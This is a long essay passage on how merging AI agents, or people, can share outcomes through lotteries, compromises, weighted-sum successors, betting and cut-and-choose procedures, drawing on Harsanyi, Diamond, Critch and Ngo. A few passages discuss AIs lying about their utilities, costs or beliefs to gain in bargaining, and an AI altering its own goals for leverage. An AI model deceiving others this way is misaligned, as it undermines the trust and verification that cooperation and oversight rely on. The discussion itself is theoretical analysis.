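A lottery can be between two compromises instead of between the two agents' favorite results. In the discussion of the 2013 post, a commenter imagines two people who can afford one raffle ticket between them, with a koala, a lemur and a macaw as prizes. The first ticket is worth 0.66 to one buyer and 1.24 to the other, the second is worth 0.64 and 1.86, and buying no ticket is worth 0.635 and 1. The commenter argues that the first buyer can use near-indifference to buying a ticket at all as leverage to get the first ticket, since the product of the buyers' gains over buying no ticket is higher for the first ticket (0.025 × 0.24 = 0.0060) than for the second (0.005 × 0.86 = 0.0043). But in the earlier comment that set up the example, the buyers can spin a wheel to choose a ticket.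 A wheel with a 57% chance of the first ticket and a 43% chance of the second raises the product to about 0.0083.

### The waste in drawing a whole goal

Paperclips and staples are unusual in leaving no room for compromise. Suppose instead that one AI wants to study the stars and another wants to make steel, and that together they control a mountain and a plain. The astronomer AI gets 0.8 units of utility from the mountain and 0.2 from the plain, and the steelmaker AI gets the reverse.

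| Plan | Astronomer AI | Steelmaker AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both sites for astronomy | 1 | 0 |
| Both sites for steel | 0 | 1 |
| Mountain for astronomy, plain for steel | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fair coin between the first two plans | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fair coin between the first plan and the third | 0.9 | 0.4 |

A coin toss for both sites gives each AI 0.5, while the compromise gives each of them 0.8 for certain. A successor that maximizes a weighted sum would choose the compromise without any draw for any weight w between 0.2 and 0.8, because the compromise scores 0.8 whatever the weights are, while astronomy on both sites scores w and steel on both sites scores 1 − w. Agents who generalized from the paperclip example and always tossed a coin for the goal would lose more than a third of what they could have had.

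A lottery can still be necessary here if one side is much stronger. Say the astronomer AI could get 0.85 without a merger and the steelmaker AI 0.2. The astronomer AI will turn down the compromise, which gives it only 0.8. A draw between the two whole goals won't work either, since the astronomer AI would demand a chance of at least 0.85 and the steelmaker AI at least 0.2, which add up to more than 1. But a fair coin flip between astronomy on both sites and the compromise gives them (0.9, 0.4), which both accept. Nash's rule selects the same point with these fallbacks.

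No fixed weight singles out (0.9, 0.4). The point lies in the middle of a flat stretch from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.8), and the only weight that supports it, 0.8, gives every point on the stretch the same score. A draw over weights reaches it, for instance with an even chance of w = 0.9, which leads to astronomy on both sites, and w = 0.5, which leads to the compromise. The agents should find the flat stretch that contains their agreed point and draw between its two ends. Those ends are the two whole goals only if no compromise lies above the line between the goals.

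### Random ballots

Some rules start from a draw between whole goals and rely on bargaining to remove the waste. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) discuss what a person should do when unsure which moral theory is right. They imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's confidence in it, an idea Nick Bostrom first suggested in 2006. The delegates negotiate, then each casts one vote. Newberry and Ord favor proportional chances voting, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning.

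If every delegate voted for its own theory's favorite, the result would be the same as drawing a theory at random. Newberry and Ord note that this resembles the random dictator rule, but they think the name is misleading because their delegates bargain before voting. Even a small party controls some of the probability, so larger parties have a reason to offer it something.

If the AIs with the mountain and the plain each had half the delegates, both would expect 0.5 from voting for their own goals. They would do better to agree that everyone votes for the compromise. If the astronomer AI instead has 90 delegates and the steelmaker AI has 10, they expect 0.9 and 0.1 without a deal, so the astronomer AI won't agree to everyone voting for the compromise. It would agree to have 30 of its delegates vote for the compromise if the steelmaker AI's 10 do the same. This trade moves the draw to the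 stretch of the frontier between astronomy on both sites and the compromise, with a 60% chance of the first and a 40% chance of the second. That draw is worth 0.92 to the astronomer AI and 0.32 to the steelmaker AI.

Newberry and Ord's example is less convincing. Kira is choosing dinner, and her parliament has 40 delegates who care only about human welfare, 30 who also care about pigs but not clams, 10 who care about all animals, and 20 who forbid pork. The options are pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would most plausibly settle on the curry, because none of them strongly objects to it. But the human-welfare delegates rank it last, since Kira would enjoy it least. If dinner were the only motion, they would be giving up a 40% chance of the pie for nothing. They would need a favor on another motion in return, which the rules allow.

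The result therefore depends heavily on how much the parliament decides at once. If the two AIs put the mountain and the plain to separate votes, without trading across the two votes, each would have an even chance at each site and expect only 0.5. Newberry and Ord recognize that deciding things separately can produce a series of choices that every theory considers worse than some alternative. Combining everything into one enormous decision avoids this, but they doubt anyone could work out what the parliament would decide.

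They are also uneasy about the draw itself, since it will sometimes select an option that almost nobody supports. They propose letting the delegates negotiate as if there will be a lottery, then choosing the option with the most votes. A person imagining the delegates can do this by stipulating that they never find out. It wouldn't work for a merger, where agents give up resources in exchange for a chance in the draw. In the example with 90 and 10 delegates, astronomy on both sites has the most votes, so the steelmaker AI would get nothing from its deal. It would foresee this and refuse the deal unless the draw were real.

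Newberry and Ord also argue that weighted sums are biased toward extreme options. Suppose again that the extremes are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A weighted sum selects a compromise at (0.55, 0.55) only if the weight is between 0.45 and 0.55, which is a good reason for agents to choose their weights carefully. It never selects a compromise at (0.45, 0.45), but that is not a defect if the agents can use a lottery, because a fair coin flip between the extremes gives each of them an expected 0.5, which both prefer to 0.45.

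### A planner that draws a utility function

Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, derive a random draw from axioms. Harsanyi's theorem is about a group's preferences, whereas theirs is about a planner's choices, which may be random. Each member i of the group has a probability distribution πᵢ over utility functions. It can describe one person whose tastes vary or a population of people who differ. For any menu of options, this distribution determines how likely the member is to choose each one. The planner is a "weighted utilitarian" in their sense if its own distribution is an average of the members':

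π = α₁π₁ + α₂π₂ + … + αₘπₘ,

where the weights are zero or positive and add up to 1. Such a planner behaves as if it drew member i with probability αᵢ and then chose as that member would. The weights are odds in a draw, and the planner never adds one member's utility to another's.

The axiom behind this rule is a Pareto condition on choice probabilities. If every member chooses x from a menu more often than y, the planner must do so too. If every member is at least twice as likely to choose x as y, the same must be true of the planner. In general, attach any number c(x) to each option x on a menu. Let ρᵢ(x) be the probability that member i chooses x from that menu, and ρ(x) the probability that the planner does. The condition is:

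if Σ ρᵢ(x)c(x) ≥ 0 for every member i, then Σ ρ(x)c(x) ≥ 0.

Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey prove that a planner with a distribution over utility functions satisfies this condition on every menu if and only if the planner is a weighted utilitarian. For a single menu, the argument resembles the proof about the frontier. If the planner's choice probabilities were not an average of the members', a line (or its equivalent in more dimensions) would separate them from every such average, and this would give numbers c that violate the condition. This argument allows the weights to differ between menus, so the harder part of the proof shows that one set of weights works for all of them.

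The theorem requires that members almost never face exact ties. The planner therefore can't have a single fixed utility function, since it would then be indifferent on some menus. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't strictly cover members with fixed goals, such as the paperclip AI, though it would if their utility functions varied slightly at random.

One example compares this planner with one that adds up utilities. Two populations of equal size choose between a and b, and b is worth 0 to everyone. In the first population, a is worth 1 to 90% of people and −1 to the rest. In the second, it is worth 1 to 30% and −1 to 70%. The total favors a, so a planner that adds utilities always picks a. This violates the condition, because each population picks b at least 10% of the time. A planner that draws one of the two populations with equal odds picks a with probability 0.6.

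Now suppose that people in the second population feel three times as strongly, so that a is worth 3 or −3 to them. The total then favors b, so the first planner switches to b. But nobody could detect this change from people's choices, because it only rescales their utilities. The planner that draws a population still picks a with probability 0.6. Being unaffected by scale is a considerable advantage for agents who can't agree on how to compare their utilities.

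The condition has a serious drawback for mergers, however, because it depends only on what members choose and not on how much they like the other options. On the menu with the mountain and the plain, the astronomer AI would always choose both sites for astronomy and the steelmaker AI both sites for steel. Neither would ever choose the compromise, so the condition forbids the planner to choose it. With equal weights, the planner tosses a coin, which gives each AI an expected utility of 0.5, although both would prefer the compromise, which gives each 0.8 for certain. If the AIs' tastes varied slightly, the planner could pick the compromise occasionally, but no more often than the AI more inclined to choose it. Respecting agreement about choice probabilities can thus conflict with the ordinary Pareto principle for expected utilities, and agents deciding whether to merge care about expected utilities.

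Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey show that the loss is limited. If every group has a positive weight, the draw achieves at least some fixed fraction of the best possible total, however strongly the groups feel. With two agents, equal weights, and utilities measured from each agent's worst result, that fraction is at least one half, because each agent has a 50% chance of its best result and no plan can give either agent more than that. For the mountain and the plain, the draw achieves 1.0 out of a possible 1.6.

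A draw between whole goals also gives no agent a reason to lie, because an agent's report of its preferences matters only if it wins the draw, and then an honest report serves it best. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey note that Allan Gibbard's 1977 study of random voting rules with this property arrives at essentially the same rule. Bargaining can reward lying. Suppose both AIs have fallbacks of 0, and the astronomer AI falsely claims to value the mountain at only 0.4. Nash's rule, applied to the false numbers, gives it a one-in-six chance of both sites and otherwise the compromise. Its true expected utility rises from 0.8 to about 0.83, and the steelmaker AI's falls to about 0.67. AIs that can inspect each other's goals can rule out such claims and choose the compromise, but AIs that can't may have a reason to accept a coin toss, even though it is wasteful.

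## Could something other than a coin share the prospects?

The paperclip and staple AIs need a coin because both know in advance which goal an equal-weight successor would pursue. A commenter on Ngo's cake example replied that agents who don't know this often don't need one. If Alice and Bob can't tell which of them will take fewer resources to provide for, they can build a successor with equal weights and let it give all the cake to whoever takes fewer. Since Alice values every slice equally, she should gladly accept slightly more than twice as much cake half the time and nothing otherwise.

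Suppose Alice and Bob like different kinds of cake, and the next harvest will make one kind twice as expensive as the other. Each kind is equally likely to be the cheaper one. The successor can afford either two cakes of the cheaper kind or one of the more expensive kind.

| Plan | Cakes for the cheaper side | Cakes for the dearer side | Cakes each side expects before the harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
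| Whole budget to the cheaper side | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Fair coin for the whole budget | 1 on average | 0.5 on average | 0.75 |
| Half the budget each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| The same number of cakes each | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Letting the harvest decide where the budget goes shares the prospects as evenly as a coin would, and it also puts the budget where it buys more. Alice and Bob don't need exactly equal weights, because the successor follows the same plan for any weight on Alice between 1/3 and 2/3.

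This works less well if one kind of cake is much more likely to be cheaper. Suppose Alice's kind has an 80% chance. The successor then gives Alice an expected 1.6 cakes and Bob 0.4, and Bob will refuse if he can expect 0.5 on his own. If his weight rises above 2/3, the successor buys only his kind, which gives him an expected 1.2 cakes and Alice none. Tossing a fair coin to choose between these two plans would give each of them an expected 0.8 cakes. So the agents may still need a coin, but they should use it to choose between plans that already take costs into account.

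Ngo replied that the proposal fails if the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. Whoever learns that no more cake is coming has a reason to break the deal, and each side has a reason to lie about how hard it is to provide cake for. Ngo's example is that each would exaggerate the difficulty. That makes sense during negotiation, because a side that expects to be harder to provide for can demand a higher weight. Once the weights are fixed, each side benefits from seeming easier to provide for.

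Ngo's worry about the friend with cheaper flour matters less here, because the friend would have to cut the price by more than half to change the result. A small discount changes the result only when the costs are nearly equal.

### How common are flat stretches?

Another commenter argued that agents will rarely need a coin, because realistic agents care about more than one cake and their Pareto frontier will usually be curved. Uncertainty about costs can produce such a curve even when both agents value every slice equally. Suppose the budget always buys one cake for Bob, but for Alice it buys any amount from zero to two cakes, with all amounts equally likely. A successor with weight w on Alice serves her whenever the amount exceeds (1 − w)/w. If A and B are the cakes that Alice and Bob expect, the frontier is

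A = 1 − B².

With equal weights, Alice expects 0.75 and Bob 0.5. With a weight of about 0.447 on Alice, each expects about 0.62, compared with 0.5 from a coin toss for the whole budget. The agents can reach any division of the prospects by adjusting the weight.

But the frontier is never curved in a large class of standard decision problems. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, study an agent that moves among finitely many states, chooses from finitely many actions in each, and cares about the long-run averages of several costs. Assuming that the process settles into a single set of recurring states under any fixed policy, they show that the frontier consists entirely of flat pieces. Each corner is a policy without randomness, and the policies at neighboring corners choose different actions in only one state.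 *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) reports the same shape for problems in which later rewards count for less.

These results contradict the commenter's claim if it is taken literally, but they barely weaken the practical point. A problem with 20 states and two actions in each has more than a million deterministic policies. Only some of them are corners of the frontier, but there may be enough to make the flat pieces very short, in which case the agents would lose almost nothing by settling for the nearest corner. A long flat piece is most likely when most of the stakes depend on one indivisible decision, as with paperclips and staples.

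When the same decision keeps coming up, the agents can also avoid staking everything on one draw. Luo and Pappas show that a policy can reach any point between two neighboring corners by randomizing only in the state where the corners' policies differ, drawing again each time the process returns to it. Suppose two agents share a computer, and a job takes two days for the first agent and four days for the second. The successor can divide the computer's time equally by picking the first agent's job with probability two-thirds. Over many jobs, each agent is almost certain to get close to half the time. The successor could also do this without randomizing, by running two short jobs for every long one.

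Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir, a computer science PhD student, asked why agents on a flat stretch of the frontier wouldn't merge into a successor whose weights make every point on that stretch equally good. Such a successor would be willing to carry out the division they agreed on, but equally willing to give one side everything. As another remedy, the AI researcher Andrew Critch suggested altering the agents' utility functions slightly so that the frontier becomes curved.

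Tiny alterations give little protection, however. Suppose the successor subtracts 1% of the square of each agent's share from that agent's utility. With equal weights it now divides the cake evenly, but if the cake would be 2% bigger when Alice eats all of it, the successor would still give her almost the whole cake. The remedy also doesn't help the paperclip and staple AIs. The only compromises of any value between their goals are lotteries, and an expected-utility agent values a lottery in proportion to its odds, no matter how its utility function is adjusted.

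### Two AIs and a safe

Unlike the agents in the earlier cases, the AIs in Dai's example of the alien safe disagree about the odds. Each is 90% sure of a different combination, so a successor that averages their beliefs tries neither. The example assumes that the AIs disagree because they started from different prior beliefs, and not because one has seen a clue that the other missed, since they could share clues before merging. It also assumes that each AI gives the other's guess practically no chance, so the successor gives each guess a probability of 0.45. Finally, it assumes that the successor has to decide whether to start at all. If each attempt costs 2 units and the contents are worth 3, the successor leaves the safe alone even if it can try the second guess after the first fails, because that plan has an expected cost of 2 + 0.55 × 2 = 3.1 units and an expected gain of only 0.9 × 3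 = 2.7.

The two AIs could instead accept a successor that would spend one dollar on each guess and devote the contents to the goal of whichever AI guessed correctly. Each AI would then expect as much from its dollar as it would without a merger. This successor judges each AI's prospects by that AI's own beliefs rather than by an average of the two AIs' beliefs.

### Weights that follow the better predictions

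Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves that agents with different beliefs need a successor of this kind if they want to reach the Pareto frontier. Two players, each with their own beliefs and utility function, choose a policy for a machine that will make observations and act on them. A policy is on the frontier exactly when it maximizes a weighted sum of the players' expected utilities, where each expectation uses that player's own beliefs. It follows that after any series of observations the machine must maximize

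w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂.

Here w₁ and w₂ are the original weights, P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of the machine's observations under the players' beliefs, and E₁ and E₂ are the players' expected utilities given those observations. A player whose beliefs predicted the observations well gains influence over what the machine does.

The proof treats the weights as probabilities in an imaginary lottery. With probability w₁, the world works as the first player believes and the first player's goal is the right one to pursue; otherwise, the world works as the second player believes and the second player's goal is the right one. A policy is on the frontier if and only if it would be best for a single agent that doesn't know which of these worlds it is in. The agent updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule as it makes observations, and these probabilities are the shifting weights. If the players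 have the same beliefs, every observation is equally likely under both players' beliefs, so the weights stay fixed and the result reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

Critch illustrates this with a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's color, but Alice is 90% sure the robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90% sure it will see a green one. The robot could give the whole cake to Alice if it sees red and to Bob if it sees green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split and 15 from a fair coin toss for the whole cake.

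No fixed weights produce this policy. Whatever the cake's color, the robot gives Alice all of it if her weight is above 2/3, gives Bob all of it if her weight is below 1/3, and gives them half each if her weight is in between. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot is indifferent between two of these divisions and could let the color break the tie. Critch and Russell (2017) check these cases too in *Servant of Many Masters* and find that at least one of Alice and Bob always expects no more than 20.

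The weights can change quickly. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice gives each of five events a probability of 0.7 while Bob gives each 0.3. If all five happen, Alice's weight becomes (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69, times Bob's, and Bob's share falls from 50% to about 1.4%. A player who gave zero probability to an event that happens loses all weight permanently. Both players accept these terms because each expects the other to make worse predictions.

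### A bet in place of a coin

Two AIs can use this result even if they agree about everything that matters to their goals. They need only an event that both can observe and neither can influence, and to which they assign different probabilities. Forges and Ray (2024), in *'Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies'*, trace the study of such devices to a 1974 paper by the game theorist Robert Aumann, who gave horse races and elections as examples.

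Suppose the paperclip AI gives some event a probability of 0.7 and the staple AI gives it 0.3. They build a successor that pursues paperclips if the event happens and staples if it doesn't. Each AI then expects a 0.7 chance that the successor will pursue its goal, instead of 0.5 with a fair coin. With the success rates used earlier, the paperclip AI expects to reach its goal with probability 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.63 and the staple AI with probability 0.7 × 0.88 ≈ 0.62, compared with 0.45 and 0.44 with the coin.

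A bet can even allow a merger that no coin could. If the two AIs had chances of 0.60 and 0.30 of winning the war, no lottery with agreed odds would satisfy both, but this bet would.

It is less clear that these gains are real. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) compares two trades. In one, Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, so they swap. In the other, Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bill thinks the chance is 1/3, and they bet a dollar against each other. In both trades, each party is better off by their own judgment. But tastes can't be mistaken, whereas Ann and Bill can't both be right about oil, and no single probability would make the bet attractive to both.

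Gilboa and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test. A change counts as an improvement only if everyone it affects prefers it and there is at least one belief they could all share and still prefer the change. The test still allows some deals between people who disagree. A founder who is 90% sure of success and an investor who puts the chance at 30% can share the risk of a new company, because both would want the deal if the investor shared the founder's estimate.

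By this test, replacing the coin with the bet is not an improvement for the paperclip and staple AIs. Each would have to expect to win more than half the time, which is impossible if they agree on the probability. Replacing the original war with the bet passes, since both would accept if they agreed that the event had, for example, a 55% chance. But the bet fails where no coin could satisfy both AIs. The plan to try both combinations on the safe also fails, because each attempt is worth making only if its guess has more than a 2/3 chance of being right, and two rival guesses can't both be that likely. So the successor that left the safe alone may have been sensible.

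The AIs could still bet if they trust their own beliefs, but each should ask why the other is so willing. Critch assumes that the players know each other's beliefs and have already revised their own in response, and calls this assumption critical. If Alice knows that Bob has seen evidence she hasn't, his eagerness to bet is a reason to revise her beliefs. She might do better to offer him some of her weight in exchange for the evidence.

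### Procedures that reward honesty

A bargaining agent can lie about its costs, beliefs, fallbacks and utilities. Ngo therefore argues that agents who can't verify each other's goals should agree on an incentive-compatible procedure instead of trying to build a weighted-sum successor. A procedure is incentive-compatible if each agent does best by following it honestly. The best-known example is "I cut, you choose".

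In the earlier example, the astronomer AI values the mountain at 0.8 and the plain at 0.2, and the steelmaker AI values them the other way round. Suppose they can divide each site, with value in proportion to area. The astronomer AI divides the land into two shares without knowing what the steelmaker AI wants. To be sure of getting half the total value by its own utilities, it puts 5/8 of the mountain in one share, and the rest of the mountain and the whole plain in the other. The steelmaker AI picks the second share, which is worth 0.875 to it, and the astronomer AI gets 0.5. Neither had to report its utilities, and each got at least as much as it would have expected from a coin toss for both sites.

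The incentive to cut evenly disappears if the cutter knows what the chooser wants. The astronomer AI could then offer just over 5/8 of the plain as one pile and keep the rest. The steelmaker AI would take that pile because it values the pile at slightly more than half of the total, and the astronomer AI would get almost 0.875 instead of 0.5.

Brânzei and Phillips (2026), in *Dueling over Multiple Pieces of Dessert*, study how a cutter, Alice, can learn enough to do this over many rounds with identical cakes. They measure how far she falls short of what she would get if she knew Bob's values from the start. If she can make a fixed number of cuts, at least two, and Bob always takes the piece he prefers, her total shortfall after T rounds grows about as fast as √T, so her average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero. Bob can slow her learning by sometimes taking the worse piece. If she doesn't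 know how much he will sacrifice to mislead her, the best general guarantee they give is a total shortfall on the order of T/log T, so her average shrinks much more slowly. A merged agent that divides similar resources every day would therefore give the cutter many chances to learn.

Cutting and choosing helps with indivisible goals only if the agents divide chances instead of resources. The paperclip AI could split 100 lottery tickets into two piles and let the staple AI choose one. The paperclip AI would make two piles of 50, which is equivalent to flipping a fair coin.

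Other procedures on Ngo's list include giving each agent sole charge of one type of decision, drawing a different agent for each decision, voting between two options, and letting one agent choose which of the others to delegate to. Ngo compares four forms that a merged agent might take:

| Form | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A complete policy, with an action for every foreseen situation | Reaches the Pareto frontier | Gives no guidance on new problems |
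| An expected-utility agent | Satisfies the axioms | Inflexible, and comes with no method for building it |
| A decision procedure | Flexible, and the agents can build it | Strategic behavior can undermine it, and it is hard to reason about |
| A decision procedure that rewards honesty | Flexible, buildable and stable under strategic behavior | Hard to design or reason about |

The last form is the basis of Ngo's coalitional agency, a tentative theory in which every agent consists of smaller agents that compete and cooperate. The smaller agents would combine their predictions through a betting market, bid for the right to carry out plans, and settle their values by the proportional chances voting that Newberry and Ord favor. Ngo takes Critch's theorem as evidence for the market, but admits that voters who can bargain before the vote gain by starting from extreme positions and demanding concessions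 to give them up.

Sudhir objects that Ngo confuses outcomes with mechanisms. A weighted sum describes the result a group should reach, and nobody proposes to reach it by just asking everyone for their utilities. A market with perfect competition, no transaction costs and no private information also reaches the frontier, and so maximizes some weighted sum. Sudhir adds that incentive compatibility can't be what defines a coalition, because any procedure can be redescribed as one that rewards honesty. The redescribed procedure includes the agents' own strategizing, so they report their goals truthfully and it strategizes on their behalf.

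The distinction between outcomes and mechanisms is correct, but it doesn't answer Ngo's main worry. A wasteful procedure is still wasteful when it is described as honest, and the market reaches the frontier only because Sudhir assumes away private information, which is the source of the problem.

How much agents need such procedures depends on what they can prove about themselves. Dai replied to Ngo by describing secure joint construction, which Dai credits to Tim Freeman. An AI that wants to prove what code it runs lets both sides watch the construction of a new AI with that code, then shuts down and leaves its resources to the new AI. Ngo answered that this proves what the AI wants only if the code contains an explicit utility function, since a neural network that nobody can interpret would reveal little about its goals. An AI might even adopt a goal to help it bargain, for instance by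 changing itself so that it really does become furious without cake. Dai suggested that the other side could look at the AI's training records, but Ngo doubted that an AI can reliably detect deception by an equally intelligent one.

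## What is Diamond's objection to Harsanyi?

The paperclip and staple AIs toss a coin because each would rather have a chance at its own goal than fight a war. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, Diamond (1967) argued that a coin toss can also appeal to someone with nothing at stake. Suppose a government has one indivisible good, and two people, A and B, have equal claims to it. The government can give the good to A or toss a fair coin to decide who gets it. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives B a chance too.

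In *Randomization and Fairness*, Segal uses the example of a kidney and two patients, each of whom values getting the kidney at 1 and not getting it at 0.

| | Kidney to A | Kidney to B | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's expected utility | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B's expected utility | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A group that maximizes the sum is indifferent among all three policies, so it has no reason to toss the coin. Segal says that Diamond and others find this so obviously wrong that they think it makes the whole utilitarian approach useless.

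The intuition that drawing lots is fair is much older than Harsanyi's theorem. In a play by Euripides, Agamemnon plans to sacrifice his daughter so that the Greek fleet can sail, and his wife tells him it would have been fair to draw lots for whose daughter should die. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) cites the trial of a seaman named Holmes, who helped put passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a ship sank in 1841. The judge held that the crew should have drawn lots, because people with equal rights are "put upon an equal footing" only in some such way.

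The judge added that drawing lots guards against partiality. Karni (1996) notes in *Social welfare functions and fairness* that the fairness of a military draft may affect the recruits' morale and how well they fight. Harsanyi could accept both arguments, because in these cases the lottery leads to better results, which a weighted sum can take into account. Diamond claims that the coin is better even if the results would be just as good without it.

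### The conflict with independence

Write (1, 0) for giving the kidney to A, (0, 1) for giving it to B, and ~ for "the group is indifferent between".

1. The claims are equal, so (1, 0) ~ (0, 1).
2. By independence, mixing each side with an equal chance of (1, 0) keeps them level: ½(1, 0) + ½(1, 0) ~ ½(0, 1) + ½(1, 0).
3. The left side is the kidney for A with certainty, and the right side is the coin. So (1, 0) ~ coin.
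4. By line 1, (0, 1) ~ coin as well.

Dropping line 1 doesn't help because a group whose preferences satisfy independence can never strictly prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results, just as with paperclips and staples.

Segal illustrates the conflict by putting two statements to an audience. The first is that if you have won a ticket to Hawaii and both of your children, whom you love equally, want it, tossing a coin between them is a good idea. The second is about a game show in which you pick one of two options before the host tosses a coin. On tails, you win whatever is in a locked box. On heads, a charity gives $1,000,000 to the schools of Northchester or Southchester, depending on your pick. Since you are indifferent between the two counties, you are indifferent between the two options.

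Both statements sound right. But suppose the box contains the same donation to Northchester. Then one option is a certain donation to Northchester, and the other is a coin toss between the counties. Anyone who accepts the second statement whatever the box contains must be indifferent between these two options, and the same reasoning applies to the children.

Independence seemed reasonable for metals because two tosses that both give gold on tails differ only on heads. Both tosses in line 2 give the kidney to A on tails, but whether this is fair to B may depend on what would have happened on heads. If B would have received the kidney, B had a chance and lost, but if A would have received it on heads too, B never had a chance. Someone who cares about this difference has a reason to consider both outcomes of the coin together, which independence doesn't allow.

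Diamond rejects the independence axiom only for the group. A and B can each satisfy all the axioms, and in Segal's table each values the coin flip exactly half as much as getting the kidney, with nothing added for fairness. Diamond's objection is also compatible with the Pareto condition. A ranks the kidney for A first, the coin flip second and the kidney for B last, while B has the opposite ranking. Because they disagree about every pair, the Pareto condition doesn't restrict how the group ranks the three options.

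The Pareto condition can even support Diamond's objection. Suppose a drug would certainly give each patient half the benefit of a kidney, a utility of 0.5. Both patients are indifferent between the drug and the coin toss, so by Pareto indifference the group is too. Anyone who thinks giving both patients the drug is better than giving A the kidney must then also think the coin toss is better than giving A the kidney. A group that maximizes the sum of utilities avoids this conclusion, but only because it ranks the drug no higher than giving A the kidney.

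In 1975, Harsanyi advised people who wanted more equality than a weighted sum provides to give up the Pareto condition and keep the axioms of rationality. Someone who cares about equal results can do this, because they can rank the drug above the coin and the coin equal to giving A the kidney. The advice doesn't help Diamond, since none of the four lines above uses the Pareto condition.

### Harsanyi's replies

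Sen took up Diamond's objection in 1970, and Harsanyi answered them both. One of his replies was that a lottery doesn't make the allocation any more equal, because one patient still gets the kidney and the other doesn't.

That is true, but it settles the matter only if nothing except the result counts. Sen and Diamond thought it morally unacceptable to treat the process of choice as irrelevant. Epstein and Segal say only that they don't accept Harsanyi's view here and that a coherent theory can do without it. But Harsanyi's own Pareto condition is about prospects. If A and B both prefer one lottery to another, the group must prefer it too, even though one of them may regret it once the draw is over. So Harsanyi can't hold that prospects are irrelevant, but he can hold that a group should care about each person's prospects without caring how they compare with anyone else's. This position is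 consistent, but the fact that somebody always goes without a kidney doesn't support it.

Segal reports Harsanyi's related reply to people who like lotteries because they spare an official from choosing between patients by age, family or contribution to society. Harsanyi says the official shouldn't be fooled, since nobody has to follow the result of the coin toss. The official is therefore still responsible for the choice, but doesn't have to say that a parent's life is worth more than a child's.

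Harsanyi also replied that people who decide for society should be held to higher standards of rationality than people who decide for themselves. If independence is a sensible rule for someone choosing an investment, it should be at least as binding on a government. In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978), he called the rationality axioms "absolutely inescapable" for policy decisions.

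Diamond and Sen doubt that independence belongs among the standards for a group, because a group, unlike a single investor, has to weigh the claims of different people. They can doubt this without asking for lower standards, so calling for higher standards doesn't answer them. Epstein and Segal support the doubt by replacing independence with weaker conditions and working out what a group that satisfies them would maximize. Their group strictly prefers the coin, yet it still has complete, transitive and continuous preferences and respects the Pareto condition. Wanting to toss again whenever it saw the result would be a serious defect in the group, but Epstein and Segal argue that the first toss changes what the two people can claim.

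Harsanyi's most interesting reply is that, even if randomness were valuable, governments would not need to add more, since accidents of birth and personal history already provide plenty. He asked why a "bureaucratic lottery" should be fairer than nature's biological lottery. One of his examples is a policy of using genetic engineering to reallocate people's genes at random. Hardly anyone thinks this would be morally better than leaving everyone's genes alone, but that conclusion seems to follow if random allocation is fair.

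Epstein and Segal agree with Harsanyi about the genes but disagree about what the example shows. In their theory, a group has a reason to randomize only when it is indifferent between the alternatives. Before anyone was born, the group might have been indifferent about who got which genes, and a random allocation would have been best. That allocation has since happened naturally, so people no longer have equal claims to the best genes, and a second lottery would make things worse. Sen (1977), in *Non-Linear Social Welfare Functions*, used the example against Harsanyi by pointing out that a utilitarian would be indifferent to the reallocation.

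Epstein and Segal make the same point more forcefully with an example of organ transplants. Suppose surgeons can exchange organs without risk or cost. When someone's kidneys fail, the state could either leave them with the loss or pick a healthy person at random and force the two to swap kidneys. Either way, one person has healthy kidneys and the other doesn't, so a utilitarian is indifferent. Most people object to the swap, and in Epstein and Segal's theory they are right to do so.

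Their reply works less well when officials choose which natural lottery to use. Suppose one of two people has to go to war, and the only difference between them is that one has green eyes and the other blue. A government might always draft the green-eyed person and say that nature chose eye color at random. Epstein and Segal answer that if society had really adopted this rule, it would no longer be indifferent about whom to draft, so their case for a lottery wouldn't apply. If it is indifferent, it should hold a lottery. They admit that their theory doesn't determine which of these is true, because it leaves open when the relevant lottery began and what weight each person had at that time. This makes the theory hard to refute with examples like Harsanyi's, but it also turns much of the disagreement about fairness into a disagreement about the starting point.

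A more practical answer is that officials who pick a rule about eye color already know who has green eyes. Saunders (2008) argues in *The equality of lotteries* that suspicion of bias in a natural lottery can be a reason to prefer an artificial one. The paper's main case is Brighton and Hove, England, where using lotteries to allocate school places led to a public outcry. A lottery at least keeps out unjust influences that would affect an auction.

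### Why an equal chance might be fair

Diamond's example shows that a coin toss can seem fair, but it doesn't explain why. Indifference can't be the whole explanation, since a utilitarian is also indifferent about forcing two people to swap kidneys. In *Selecting people randomly* (1984), the philosopher John Broome argued that a utilitarian approach to the question is inadequate. He later developed a theory in which fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. A claim is a reason for someone to have a good that is owed to that person.

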